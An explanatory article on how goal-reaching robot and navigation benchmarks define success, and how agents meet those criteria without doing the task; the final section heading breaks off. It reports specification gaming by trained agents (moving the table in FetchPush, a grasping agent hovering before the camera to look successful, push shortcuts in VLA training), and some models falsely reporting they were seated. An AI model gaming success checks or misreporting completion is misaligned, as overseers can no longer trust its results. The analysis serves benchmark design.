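# Success criteria in goal-reaching environments and how agents can satisfy them without doing the task

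## How goal-reaching benchmarks decide that a task is solved

A goal-reaching benchmark is a test in which an artificial agent, usually a simulated robot, starts in one situation and has to bring about another. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare methods for navigation, robot manipulation and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to reach many goals. The main result is nearly always a success rate, the percentage of attempts that satisfy a fixed rule.

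Goal-reaching tasks vary a good deal. In Cube, from the OGBench suite, a simulated robot arm must move a small cube to the position shown in an image of the same scene. In point-goal navigation, an agent starts in a building it has never seen and receives the goal as a distance and a direction. In the version that *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) describes, the agent can turn by 30 degrees, move forward by 25 cm, or stop. In vision-and-language navigation, the agent instead receives an instruction in words, such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink", an example from *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026).

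Each attempt at one goal is an *episode*, which runs from the starting state until the agent stops, succeeds or runs out of steps. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing the next action from the goal and what it has observed so far. The states and actions of an episode form its *trajectory*, and the *success criterion* is the rule for judging from the trajectory and the goal whether the episode was solved. Goals often come from recordings. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Joint World Action Models Through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization*, take one image from a recorded trajectory as the start and the image 25 steps later as the goal (a *goal offset* of 25), and allow the agent 50 steps to reach the goal.

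### The four choices in a criterion

Let τ stand for the trajectory, with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and g for the goal. A success criterion is a function C(τ, g) that equals 1 for a solved episode and 0 for any other. Most criteria in use have this form:

A goal-reaching benchmark counts a task as solved if the agent's trajectory τ meets a condition H and the agent gets close enough to the goal g at one or more of the time steps in a set K. To measure closeness at time t, the benchmark applies a function f to both the state s_t and the goal, then checks that the distance d(f(s_t), f(g)) is at most ε. The success criterion C(τ, g) is 1 if both requirements are met and 0 otherwise.

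Here f selects the quantities to compare, d is the distance between them, ε is the distance threshold, K is the set of moments when the check takes place, and H contains any conditions that must hold along the way. The success rate is the average of C over all test episodes. The benchmark's designer has to choose f, d, ε, K and H, and can make a poor choice for any of them.

In Cube, f keeps only the cube's three coordinates. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Aim Short to Reach Far* that the rule ignores orientation and the gripper's position, so a cube at the target passes even if it is lying on the wrong face or still in the gripper. In Scene-play, a harder OGBench task in Kim and Sreenath's tests, the cube, drawer and window must each be within 0.04 of their targets, and every button must be in its target state, all at the same moment.

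Navigation criteria consider only the agent's position, so a benchmark must define which point to measure to and how to measure the distance. A robot cannot stand in the space occupied by a target object such as a sofa, so *LocalNav* (2026) follows a common convention and measures to a viewpoint, a place from which the object is visible. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommend the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that the agent could travel, because an agent can be close to its goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall.

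The threshold ε in navigation is usually based on the size of the robot's body, but there is no agreed formula. Anderson and colleagues (2018), a working group that set out to unify the field's methods, proposed twice the body width, which gave 0.4 m for their 0.2 m wide agent. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) uses the radius of the LoCoBot, a low-cost mobile robot, which it gives as 0.2 m. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) models its agent on the same robot but gives the radius as 0.18 m and doubles it to 0.36 m. The 2018 rule would have given 0.72 m for a robot of that size. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) again uses a single radius, 0.2 m.

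Benchmarks differ in when they check whether the agent has reached the goal. Under *first-hit success*, K contains every moment of the episode, so the agent only has to enter the goal region once. Under *final-state success*, K contains only the last moment. Many navigation benchmarks instead check when the agent takes a *stop action* to declare that it has finished; if it never does, K is empty and the episode fails. The choice of rule can change the result. *StopWatch* (2026) describes an episode in which a rival system, LightNav-0, came within 0.01 m of its target, a rug, then carried on and stopped 1.3 m away. With a threshold of 0.25 m, the episode is a success under the first-hit rule and a failure under the other two.

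Most benchmarks place few requirements on what happens between start and goal, and often the only one is a limit on the number of steps. *Sim2Real Predictivity* is an exception. It allowed 200 steps and also capped collisions at 40, to avoid breaking the physical robot used for the same tests.

### Thresholds in current use

Several 2026 papers use the same four simulated control tasks: Cube, TwoRoom, Push-T and Reacher. These are the tasks for which trained versions of LeWorldModel, a learned model that predicts how a scene will respond to actions, have been released. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes TwoRoom as the simplest, with a point moving around an arena of two rooms connected by a single door. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle, and in Reacher, a jointed arm has to reach a given pose.

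Object-goal navigation, in which the agent must find any example of a category such as a chair or a toilet, has the widest spread of success radii. Much of this work uses HM3D, a collection of scanned real buildings. *RTNav* (2026) uses a radius of 0.10 m on the first version of the HM3D benchmark, 0.20 m on the second, and 0.25 m on OVON, a variant with 49 categories in its test set. *SuperNav* (2026) lists radii of 0.2, 0.25 and 1 m for other published systems. Two systems with the 1 m radius, WMNav and MSGNav, do not require a stop action for success; their evaluation code uses the agent's position when the run ends.

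| Task | Quantities compared with the goal | Threshold | Moment of the check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Agent's position, straight line | Below 16 units | Any step | Kim and Sreenath; Liu and colleagues |
| Push-T | Agent's and block's positions, four coordinates in one distance; block's angle | Below 20 units; below π/9 rad (20°) | Any step | Kim and Sreenath; Liu and colleagues |
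| Cube | Cube's position | At most 4 cm | Any step | Kim and Sreenath; Liu and colleagues |
| Reacher | Each of two joint angles | Below 0.05 rad (about 3°) | Any step | Kim and Sreenath; Liu and colleagues |
| Language-guided navigation | Agent's position | Typically 3 m | End of episode | Wang and colleagues |
| Point-goal navigation | Agent's position | 0.2 to 0.4 m (papers of 2018 to 2022) | Stop action | Anderson and colleagues; *Success Weighted by Completion Time*; *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* |
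| Object-goal navigation | Agent's position, often against the nearest viewpoint | 0.1 to 1 m | Stop action in most protocols | *RTNav*; *SuperNav* |

Success radii in object-goal navigation are hard to compare because some are measured from the object and others from a viewpoint near it. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) requires the agent to stop within 1.0 m of the object, in a pose from which the object is visible. This may cover much the same area of floor as a 0.1 m radius around each nearby viewpoint. WMNav also uses 1 m but measures it from the viewpoint, which makes its criterion five times looser than the 0.2 m that *SuperNav* lists for another system, ApexNav.

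### Criterion, reward and task

In reinforcement learning, the *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. The success criterion applies to finished episodes, and designers are free to reward things that it ignores. *OVRL-V2* (2023) does this for image-goal navigation, where the goal is a photograph taken at the target location. Its reward includes a bonus for stopping inside the goal radius and another for stopping within 25 degrees of the right heading. It also adds a small amount for every reduction in distance or angle and subtracts a fixed amount per step. The rewards for reducing the angle apply only inside the goal radius and cancel out if the agent leaves, so the agent gains nothing by walking in and out. Only the bonus for stopping inside the radius corresponds to a usual success criterion. The other terms are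 meant to make learning easier, and *OVRL-V2* reports that the full reward substantially improved performance, especially the efficiency of the routes.

The reward and the success criterion are the same rule when the reward is 1 at the step where the episode meets the criterion and 0 at every other step, and the episode ends there. The expected total reward is then the success rate. Wang and colleagues write the objective of language-guided navigation as a success rate, the probability that the agent's final position is within the threshold distance of the target. However, the training methods they describe have different objectives. Imitation learning raises the probability of the expert's action at each step, and reinforcement learning maximises the sum of whatever rewards the designer chose.

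Kim and Sreenath's controller plans by proposing several action sequences and ranking them by the squared distance between the encodings of the predicted final image and the goal image. Success, however, depends on positions and angles inside the simulator, which the controller cannot access. A sequence can therefore rank well and fail the success criterion, or the reverse.

The *task* is what the benchmark's builders want done, and it may be written down only as a sentence in the documentation. The criterion is a measurable stand-in for it. How much the difference between the two matters depends on how the agent is trained. When the criterion is also the reward, training favours any behaviour that satisfies it, wanted or unwanted. Training a policy only to copy competent demonstrations doesn't have this effect, though the policy can still satisfy the criterion by luck.

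### Spurious success, gaming and honest failure

A *spurious success* is an episode that meets the criterion without the agent doing the intended task, whatever the cause. *LeWAM* (2026) uses the phrase for certain Cube episodes and excludes them by adding a check on the end-effector, the working tip of the arm. *Gaming* is spurious success that arises because training, search or deliberate choice favoured whatever meets the criterion. Gaming can increase with every round of optimisation, but there is no particular reason to expect more training to raise the rate of spurious successes due to luck.

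An honest failure is an episode in which the agent neither did the task nor met the criterion. *HarnessVLN* (2026) reports one from R2R, a standard set of route instructions. The instruction was to go down the stairs and enter the room on the left, and the agent ended 6.48 m from the goal. A criterion can also fail an agent that did the task. In an object-goal episode from *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), the agent found a television that was missing from the benchmark's annotations. The nearest annotated television was 11.3 m away, so the benchmark counted the episode as a failure.

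Odd behaviour alone is not evidence of gaming. If the task is only to get a cube to a certain place, an arm that shoves it there instead of lifting it has done the task. Liu and colleagues counted detours in Push-T, which they defined as stretches where the error rose clearly above its earlier minimum. All 89 of their planner's successes from standard starts contained a detour. A judge who expected steady progress might have marked these runs down, but moving away from a distant goal at first can be the right way to reach it.

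Distinguishing an unexpected but valid solution from a spurious success requires a description of the task that is independent of the success criterion, and such a description may lack the detail to settle even a simple case. Another R2R instruction in *HarnessVLN* asks the agent to cross a room and wait in the archway in front of the podium. The agent stopped 2.39 m from the end of the route, and the episode counted as a success. The criterion compares only positions, so it cannot show whether the agent was standing in the archway.

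### Why one percentage cannot separate the four choices

The success criterion combines its conditions into a single 1 or 0 for each episode, so readers cannot tell from the average which conditions agents failed to meet. An agent that stops 30 cm short of the goal and an agent that crosses the goal and then moves away both score 0.

*Embodied Agents Take Control* measures how much the choice of success criterion can change a score. A volunteer without a research background steered through 100 object-goal episodes on the first version of HM3D, and the paper scored the same episodes under several distance thresholds, with and without a requirement that the target be visible. The scores ranged from 43% to 97%, while the volunteer's own estimate was above 95%. On the second version, where one person again did 100 episodes, the same set of episodes scored between 55% and 93%. Someone who saw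 only the 43% would probably conclude that people have trouble finding a chair in a scanned house.

The reported success rate also depends on which episodes are included, although that choice is not part of the success criterion. Kim and Sreenath leave out starts that already satisfy the rule, while Liu and colleagues keep them and count them as successes for every controller, so their Cube percentages would not be comparable even if everything else matched. In *INTACT* (2026), a random policy, whose actions don't depend on the goal, scored 49% on Cube under the original evaluation and 15.67% under a corrected one that removes already-solved starts, samples episodes differently and fixes some defects in the evaluator.

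Scoring the same episodes twice, with only one choice in the success criterion changed, isolates the effect of that choice. Language-guided navigation comes close to this with two measures. The ordinary success rate checks the agent's final position, while the oracle success rate, the field's name for first-hit success, applies the same threshold at every step. Wang and colleagues interpret a large gap between the two as a sign that the agent has trouble knowing when to stop. A reader with only one of the two figures could not tell an agent that stops at the wrong moment from one that never finds the place.

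## What a distance threshold measures and what it leaves out

A distance rule can fail because it compares the wrong quantities, and a tight threshold does little to fix that. A rule that compares sensible quantities can still fail if its threshold is too loose.

### Straight-line and travelled distance

Suppose an agent stops 0.8 m from its goal but on the wrong side of a wall, and the shortest route to the goal, through a door down the corridor, is 9 m long. With a threshold of 1 m, the episode is a success by straight-line distance but a failure by geodesic distance. Anderson and colleagues recommended geodesic distance in 2018 because of cases like this.

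A straight line between two points is never longer than a route between them, so changing from straight-line to geodesic distance can turn successes into failures but never the reverse. How often this happens depends partly on the size of the robot. The centre of a round robot cannot be closer to a wall than the robot's radius, and neither can the goal if the robot could stand there. If the robot and the goal are on opposite sides of a wall, they are therefore at least one body width apart, plus the thickness of the wall. This means an agent cannot meet a threshold of one body width or less through a wall, even under a straight-line rule. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* uses a threshold of 0.36 m for a robot with a radius of 0.18 m, which is exactly one body width. The 2018 default of twice the body width exceeds this limit. With an agent 0.2 m wide and a threshold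 of 0.4 m, a straight-line rule could give a false success across any wall thinner than 0.2 m.

The risk is much greater at the 3 m radius typical of language-guided navigation. An agent could stand one storey directly below its goal and still be less than 3 m away in a straight line.

Computing geodesic distance requires knowing where the robot can and cannot go, which is easy in a simulator and harder in a real building. The goal must also be a place the robot can reach. Anderson and colleagues took the start and goal of each test route from free space and checked that a path joined them. That works for a point on the floor, but not when the goal is an object such as a sofa.

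### What counts as reaching an object

A second working group proposed a more detailed criterion for object-goal navigation in *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020). They reasoned that a robot looks for an object in order to do something with it, such as pick it up or open it, so success should mean that the robot is in a position to do so. They required the agent to take a stop action in a valid position, close to the object's surface, with the object in view.

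"ObjectNav Revisited" measures closeness in a straight line from a point representing the agent to the surface of the object, and suggests 1 m as a starting radius. This differs from the 2018 recommendation to measure distance along the shortest walkable path because the distance has a different purpose here. It roughly indicates whether the robot could reach the object with an arm, which doesn't have to follow the floor.

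Measuring to the surface instead of the centre matters most for large objects. A robot touching the end of a 2 m sofa is already 1 m from the sofa's centre. A radius measured to the centre would have to be well over a metre to accept that robot comfortably, and it would then also accept a robot standing that far from a mug. Measuring to the surface lets one radius work for both objects. To save computation, Batra and colleagues allowed benchmarks to replace the true surface with a bounding box, the smallest box that fits around the object. This brings back some of the error, because the box around a large L-shaped sofa also encloses empty floor.

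The visibility condition rules out objects that are nearby but hidden behind a wall or in a closed cupboard. Under a straight-line distance rule alone, a robot in a bedroom could succeed by stopping within 1 m of a television in the living room next door. The suggested standard was lenient, requiring only one pixel of the object to be in view.

Batra and colleagues also described a weaker version called *oracle visibility*, which only requires that the agent could see the object from where it stopped by turning its camera. This still excludes the television behind the wall, but it accepts an agent that stops with its back to the object. They thought this version suitable for tests of path finding, where a separate system would take over once the robot arrived.

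A valid position is one where the robot's body fits. Batra and colleagues pointed out that an agent moving through a simulator normally meets this condition automatically. The condition is useful when designers list acceptable positions in advance. Without it, the list could include points on top of a table or inside a wardrobe, and an agent could succeed by stopping near a place that no robot could occupy.

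Two competitions in 2020 turned these recommendations into different working rules. The organisers of the Habitat challenge laid a fine grid over the floor and kept the navigable points that were inside the object's bounding box or within 1 m of it, and from which an agent could see the object if it turned its camera the right way (oracle visibility). An agent succeeded if it stopped within 0.1 m of one of these viewpoints. The 1 m limit represented the robot's reach and was measured in a straight line, while the 0.1 m limit was measured along the shortest navigable path (geodesic distance). RoboTHOR, a challenge with both simulated and physical rooms, required the object to be within 1 m and in the camera's view when the agent stopped. In the physical rooms, the organisers checked the images by hand. An agent that stopped beside a chair but faced away from it could pass in Habitat but would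 fail in RoboTHOR.

The 2026 work described above still uses both approaches. *LocalNav* follows the Habitat pattern, and *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* is closer to RoboTHOR. The radius around the viewpoint has changed most. If the viewpoints follow the 2020 rule, a radius of 0.1 m lets the agent stop up to 1.1 m from the object's bounding box. The 1 m radius that WMNav uses extends this to 2 m. The larger radius also weakens the visibility condition, because the designers checked the view from the viewpoint, not from where the agent stopped. An agent 0.1 m from a viewpoint will nearly always have much the same view, but an agent 1 m away may be around a corner.

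### Coordinates left out of the comparison

Every success criterion ignores part of the situation, as the Cube rule ignores the gripper. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a variant of the Cube task, CubeDiagonal, in which the robot has to hold the cube by opposite edges instead of by its flat faces. A check on the cube's final position would accept either grip.

A test that uses images can easily leave out depth. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on 1,000 cases called the Embodied Agent Arena. In 56 of the cases, each model had to trace a path through a three-dimensional scene. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, put both ends of the path in the correct regions of the image in 35 cases, but 21 of those paths failed a boundary condition in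 three dimensions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in 45 cases, and 16 of those paths failed in the same way. A benchmark that checked only the positions of the endpoints in the image would have accepted all 37 failed paths.

Some criteria do include velocity. In PlaceSphere, a manipulation task in the same collection, the robot must put a sphere on a bin, and the sphere must be at rest at the end. Without that last condition, a sphere rolling across the bin could count as a success. It also matters which object's position the rule measures, because the gripper can come very close to its target without picking up the sphere. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash brought the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target point above the sphere, but four later checks found that the gripper was not holding anything, and the sphere had moved from where it started.

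However, adding more coordinates does not always help, because many have nothing to do with the task. An agent that places a cube correctly should not fail because its elbow is at a different angle from the one in the goal recording. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) make this argument about training as well as evaluation in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*.

*Hindsight relabelling* is a technique for learning from recorded attempts. The training program treats a state that the robot reached later in a recording as the goal of the earlier steps, so even an unsuccessful attempt becomes an example of how to reach somewhere. In benchmarks such as OGBench, researchers often use the whole state as the goal. The robot then has to match the posture, gripper state and velocities it had in that state, as well as the object's position.

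Vélez García and colleagues instead treat each state as an example of every goal that it satisfies. A recording that ends with the cube at a certain position is then an example of how to get the cube there, whatever the arm was doing. Each goal comes with a query, a list of ones and zeros that marks which coordinates matter. They tested the idea with five learning methods on five manipulation tasks, using OGBench's official success criteria. Average success was 24.5% with whole-state goals, 55.0% with queries, and 60.6% with training directly on the coordinates in the official criterion. In PointMaze, where a point moves through a maze and the state contains little besides its position, the three approaches scored 47.2%, 47.5% and 47.6%. These nearly equal scores are good evidence that the improvement in manipulation came from removing irrelevant coordinates.

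The experiment uses the official criterion to judge success, so it doesn't establish that the criterion leaves out the right things, but it does give some idea of what a position-only score can miss. On one version of the Cube task, a single trained model had a perfect score on the official test of the cube's position. Vélez García and colleagues then changed the query so that the same model had to match the cube's position and orientation together, and this remained difficult. Whether that counts against the model depends on the job, since orientation hardly matters for a plain cube but would matter a great deal for a full cup.

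### Combining several errors into one number

Once designers have chosen the coordinates, they have to decide how to combine the errors. Reacher checks its two joint angles separately, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on the other. Push-T uses a *pooled norm*, a single distance calculated from several errors. If a is the agent's distance from its goal position and b is the block's distance from its own, the positions pass when

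√(a² + b²) < 20.

The block's angle has a separate limit of 20 degrees. How far out of position the block can be depends on how far off the agent is. If the agent is exactly in place, the block can be almost 20 units off. If the agent is 16 units off, the block must be less than 12 units off. If the agent is 21 units off, the episode cannot pass at that moment, even if the block is exactly in place.

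Nam and colleagues describe the aim of Push-T as pushing the block into a target pose, with no requirement for where the agent should finish. By that description, the pooled rule can reject an episode in which the agent did the task. In the tests by Kim and Sreenath, however, the goal is an image from a recording, and both the agent and the block appear in it. If the task is to recreate the image, the agent's position is part of the task. But a single failure under the pooled rule doesn't show whether the agent or the block was out of place.

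Averaging can also hide a large error in a single coordinate. During training, Vélez García and colleagues average the squared errors of the coordinates marked in the query and compare the result with a threshold ε. If n coordinates are active and all but one match exactly, the remaining error can be as large as √(nε). A threshold that allows an error of 4 cm when one coordinate is active therefore allows 12 cm in one of nine. Designers can avoid this by tightening ε as n grows, since the method allows a different threshold for each query. Averaging also combines errors in different units, such as metres and radians, so the choice of scale determines how much each error matters. Vélez García and colleagues note that other measures can replace the squared difference for angles and rotations.

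### What happens when the threshold changes

With a fixed threshold, small differences in where the agent stops can change its score. Batra and colleagues describe a robot that repeats nearly the same journey but, because of motor noise, sometimes stops just inside the success radius and scores 1, and sometimes stops just outside and scores 0. They reported high variance of this kind in practice. Anderson and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 reporting scores at several thresholds as an additional measure.

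In *NAV4MANIP*, Feng, Kang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for robots that must travel to an object and then grasp it with a multi-fingered hand. They were concerned that stopping within 3 m of a reference point, the usual standard in language-guided navigation, is weak evidence that the robot can do anything useful next. The object may be out of reach or hidden, or the robot may have approached it from the wrong side. They tested 16 grasps from each robot's final position, using the same grasping system for every navigation method. End-to-end success required the robot to stop within 0.6 m of the reference point and grasp the object.

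| System | Within 3 m | Within 1.5 m | Within 1 m | Within 0.6 m | Grasp from final position | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | 35.7% | 14.7% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| Uni-NaVid | 30.2% | 14.0% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 1.94% | 1.94% |
| Nav4Manip | 90.3% | 85.3% | 81.8% | 71.3% | 61.17% | 56.31% |

These results from Feng and colleagues are for tasks with written instructions. NaVid has a clear lead over Uni-NaVid at 3 m but falls behind at 1 m. NaVid loses about 87% of its successes when the radius shrinks from 3 m to 0.6 m, while Nav4Manip loses about 21%. If a robot's stopping points were spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 3 m, only 4% would be within 0.6 m of the centre. NaVid keeps 13% of its successes, so it does aim for the goal, though not very precisely. Nav4Manip is about two and a half times as successful as NaVid at 3 m and 15 times as successful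 at 0.6 m, a difference the 3 m column alone would not show.

Some of this gap comes from differences in training. Feng and colleagues designed Nav4Manip to stop where a grasp will work and trained it on examples of successful and unsuccessful positions. They gave the other systems one round of training on the new benchmark. The table is therefore weak evidence about which navigation method is better in general, but it shows how much the score for the same stopping points can depend on the success criterion.

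Feng and colleagues compared their system, Nav4Manip, with GPT-6 Astra in a smaller test of ten episodes. Astra reached all ten goals at 1.5 m, nine at 1 m and six at 0.6 m, and its runs led to five successful grasps. Nav4Manip reached eight goals at every radius, and its runs led to seven successful grasps. Ten episodes are too few to rank the two reliably, but which system scored higher again depended on the threshold.

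Even the 0.6 m radius misses differences in the robot's final pose that affect whether it can grasp the object. At one stage of development, Feng and colleagues added an assistant that examined failed attempts and suggested corrections, such as moving closer, turning the robot's base or approaching around an obstacle. They kept the same navigation model and grasping system. The share of runs ending within 0.6 m rose only from 60.9% to 64.3%, while grasp success rose from 38.18% to 53.88%. Most of the benefit evidently came from changes in the robot's heading or its exact position inside the circle, which the 0.6 m test could not detect.

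Robot arms show the same sensitivity at a smaller scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Experiments and Benchmark for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks*, Aumjaud, McAuliffe and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated six-jointed arm to bring its tip to a target and scored it at thresholds of 50, 20, 10 and 5 mm. When the target moved to a new random place in each episode, only two of the nine learning methods did much better than chance. These were the algorithms SAC and TD3, each combined with hindsight relabelling.

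| Threshold | SAC with relabelling | TD3 with relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 67% | 64% |
| 20 mm | 10% | 17% |
| 10 mm | 1% | 3% |
| 5 mm | 0% | 1% |

With random targets, most of the fall in success rate came as the threshold tightened from 50 to 20 mm. Aumjaud and colleagues also report a dramatic drop below 20 mm for fixed targets, but TD3 without relabelling still succeeded in every episode at 10 mm and in half of them at 5 mm. On the physical arm, no method succeeded at 10 mm with either fixed or random targets.

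The steep fall is partly due to geometry. The success region for an arm is a sphere, and reducing its radius from 50 to 20 mm removes about 94% of its volume. The reward may have contributed too. The penalty at each step was the square of the arm's distance from the target in metres. This was 0.0025 at 50 mm and 0.0004 at 20 mm, so closing the last few centimetres improved the reward very little. Aumjaud and colleagues did not test this explanation.

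### Close to the seat but not sitting

Some tasks depend on the agent's posture rather than its distance from a target. The Embodied Agent Arena includes eight tasks in which the agent controls a body and must sit on a piece of furniture. Huang and colleagues found that none of the ten models completed any of them. Astra came within 20 cm of the target and issued a sit action in five of the eight episodes, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in seven. They would have scored at least 63% and 88% if success had meant coming within 20 cm of the seat, but both scored zero because the benchmark requires the body to be seated.

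In one episode with a couch, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each issued the sit action, reported that they were seated, and stopped, after 44 and 70 rounds of decisions respectively. Both failed the check. The command had not seated them, and neither model had detected this.

The details of the benchmark's check are private, and Huang and colleagues could not tell which condition of posture or contact was missing. No model has a recorded success, so it is also hard to rule out that the check rejects some episodes in which the body is seated. A run known to be correct that passes the check would help settle this. A smaller radius would not solve the problem in either case, because a body standing with its legs against a couch is just as close to it as a body sitting on it. A criterion for sitting has to test posture or contact directly.

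## How training and planning find unintended ways to meet the criterion

A training program or planner that searches for any behavior that meets the success criterion can find one that does so without doing the task, and use it in nearly every episode.

For a given goal, let A be the set of trajectories that the criterion accepts, and D the set in which the agent does the task. The success rate is the probability that a trajectory falls in A, and it has two parts:

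P(A) = P(A and D) + P(A but not D).

The second part is the rate of spurious success. Training on the success signal alone raises the total without distinguishing between the two parts. Which part grows depends on which accepted trajectories the agent happens to produce early on and how reliably it can repeat them.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a block and set it down on a mark, and the criterion checks only where the block ends up. Early in training, the arm does this correctly in 2% of attempts. In another 8%, it knocks the block onto the mark with the side of its gripper, and the rest fail. Both kinds of success earn a reward of 1.

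*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and improves it by trial and error in simulation. The model makes a group of attempts at the same scenario (eight in the settings given in the paper's 2025 version). Each attempt scores 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

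With the probabilities above, about 49% of groups contain at least one knock, and only 15% contain a correct pick. If one attempt in a group succeeds, the average is 0.125, so that attempt is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below. A knock and a pick get the same credit. Because knocks happen more often, they get more credit overall and become still more common in the next round.

A simplified learner that chooses between picking, knocking and failing shows where this leads. Let pᵢ be the probability of route i, which is proportional to exp(θᵢ), and let J be the overall success rate. If the learner follows the average gradient in small steps, each θᵢ changes in proportion to

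pᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where rᵢ is the reward for that route. Since r is 1 for both picks and knocks, the gap between their θ values grows in proportion to (1 − J)(p_knock − p_pick). This is positive whenever knocks are more common, so the ratio of knocks to picks keeps rising:

| Overall success rate | Picks | Knocks | Picks as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 45.4% | 9% |
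| 90% | 3.2% | 86.8% | 4% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 97.9% | 1% |

Picks become more common at first and then decline, even though the reward never penalises them. A researcher who watched only the success rate would see steady improvement. Because of the factor (1 − J), learning almost stops once knocking works nearly every time, so picks do not become common again. Li and colleagues' program likewise discards any group of attempts that all succeed, because there is no difference between them to learn from.

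A real policy is more complicated, since practicing one route can improve the other. The routes may also differ in reliability. If grasping, lifting and placing each work 80% of the time, a full pick works only 51% of the time, while a single push might work 80% of the time. The policy with the highest expected reward would then push in every episode. With enough training, the arm could come to favor pushing even if it began by picking far more often.

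Training can't reinforce an unintended solution until the agent produces a trajectory that the criterion accepts. Li and colleagues found that training failed completely when the initial model never succeeded, and that it brought negligible improvement when the model succeeded in under 5% of attempts. A lucky success can therefore lead to gaming, because it gives training something to reinforce.

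A planner that ranks several proposed action sequences, as Kim and Sreenath's does, can find the same shortcut without any training. If such a planner drew 64 sequences with the starting probabilities above, it would have a 99.5% chance of including a knock and a 73% chance of including a pick. It would usually have both to choose from, so its choice would depend mainly on how it scores them. A small penalty for time or effort would favour the knock.

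### Moving the table and blocking the camera

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples at the time, several of which involve robot arms.

One entry in the collection comes from FetchPush, a simulated task in which a robot arm has to push a box to a target location on a table. A policy trained with hindsight relabelling learned to get the box there by moving the table. The Farama Foundation maintains the current version of the task, which counts the box as having reached the goal when its straight-line distance from the target is less than 0.05 m. Because the target is a point in space, the arm can meet this criterion by dragging the table, without changing the box's place on the tabletop.

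The criterion lacked the condition that the table should stay where it was, or equivalently that the box should move relative to the table. A designer could add this condition or fix the table to the floor in the simulator. FetchPush similarly prevents grasping by locking the gripper's fingers, so the arm has to push.

In a Lego-stacking example from the same article, the agent was meant to put a red brick on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the agent turned the brick over instead of stacking it. A reader commenting on *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong asked why the robot hadn't put the red brick upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised that face even higher. The reader suggested that this might have taken too much effort compared with just turning the brick over. That fits the worked example, where training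 settles on an accepted route that is easy to find, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

The success signal can also come from people. DeepMind describes an agent trained on a grasping task with human feedback, an example it credits to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). People judged the agent's behaviour on video, a reward model learned to predict their judgements, and training maximised the predicted reward. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it was grasping the object.

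In effect, the criterion required only that the scene look like a grasp from one camera, with no check that the hand was touching the object. Tightening a distance threshold in the image would not have helped, because the hand and the object already overlapped there. A contact sensor or a second camera to the side would have revealed the gap.

### Pushing instead of grasping

Robot policies of the 2020s often learn first by copying demonstrations and then by trial and error. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trial and error in simulation as effective for improving vision-language-action models with fewer additional demonstrations. The trial-and-error stage usually uses the simulator's success signal as its reward.

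Li and colleagues found a new behaviour they called *pushcut*, short for "push-driven shortcut", in RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In one task, Move Can Pot, the robot has to move a can to a place beside a pot. The model first learned from 1,000 demonstrations, in all of which the robot grasped the can, moved it and put it down. After trial-and-error training, the model pushed the can to the target instead. Pushing also replaced grasping in tasks where the robot has to place one object to the left or right of another.

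The reward was 1 if the simulator judged the task complete and 0 otherwise, whatever the arm did along the way. It did not require the robot to grasp and lift the object, though perhaps it should have. The success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2% in Move Can Pot and from 37.5% to 45.3% in the version of the placing task with the target on the left. These rates count both grasps and pushes, so they don't show how much of either increase came from pushing.

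The demonstrations contained no pushes, so the first ones must have come from variation during training. They may have been failed grasps that happened to nudge the can into place. Li and colleagues had encouraged variation by making the choice of actions more random and by letting each update raise the probability of unlikely actions further than usual. They also removed a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. If the reference had been the model trained on demonstrations, that penalty would have discouraged pushing.

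Li and colleagues report that their changes to increase exploration improved performance by 10 to 15% on a set of long tasks. In another test, a model that had seen one demonstration per task improved from 48.9% to 96.9% on average across four sets of tasks. The model evidently did not need most of the other demonstrations to score highly. But the demonstrations had also shown it how people did the tasks, so with fewer of them the result depends more on the success signal.

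A policy that exploited errors in the simulator's physics would probably lose its advantage on a real robot. Li and colleagues tested four tasks on physical arms after training only in simulation, and average success rose from 17.5% to 38.5%. The improvement as a whole is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the simulator. But the four tasks did not include those in which they reported pushcut, so the test doesn't show whether the pushes would work on a real table.

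### False completion and repeated attempts

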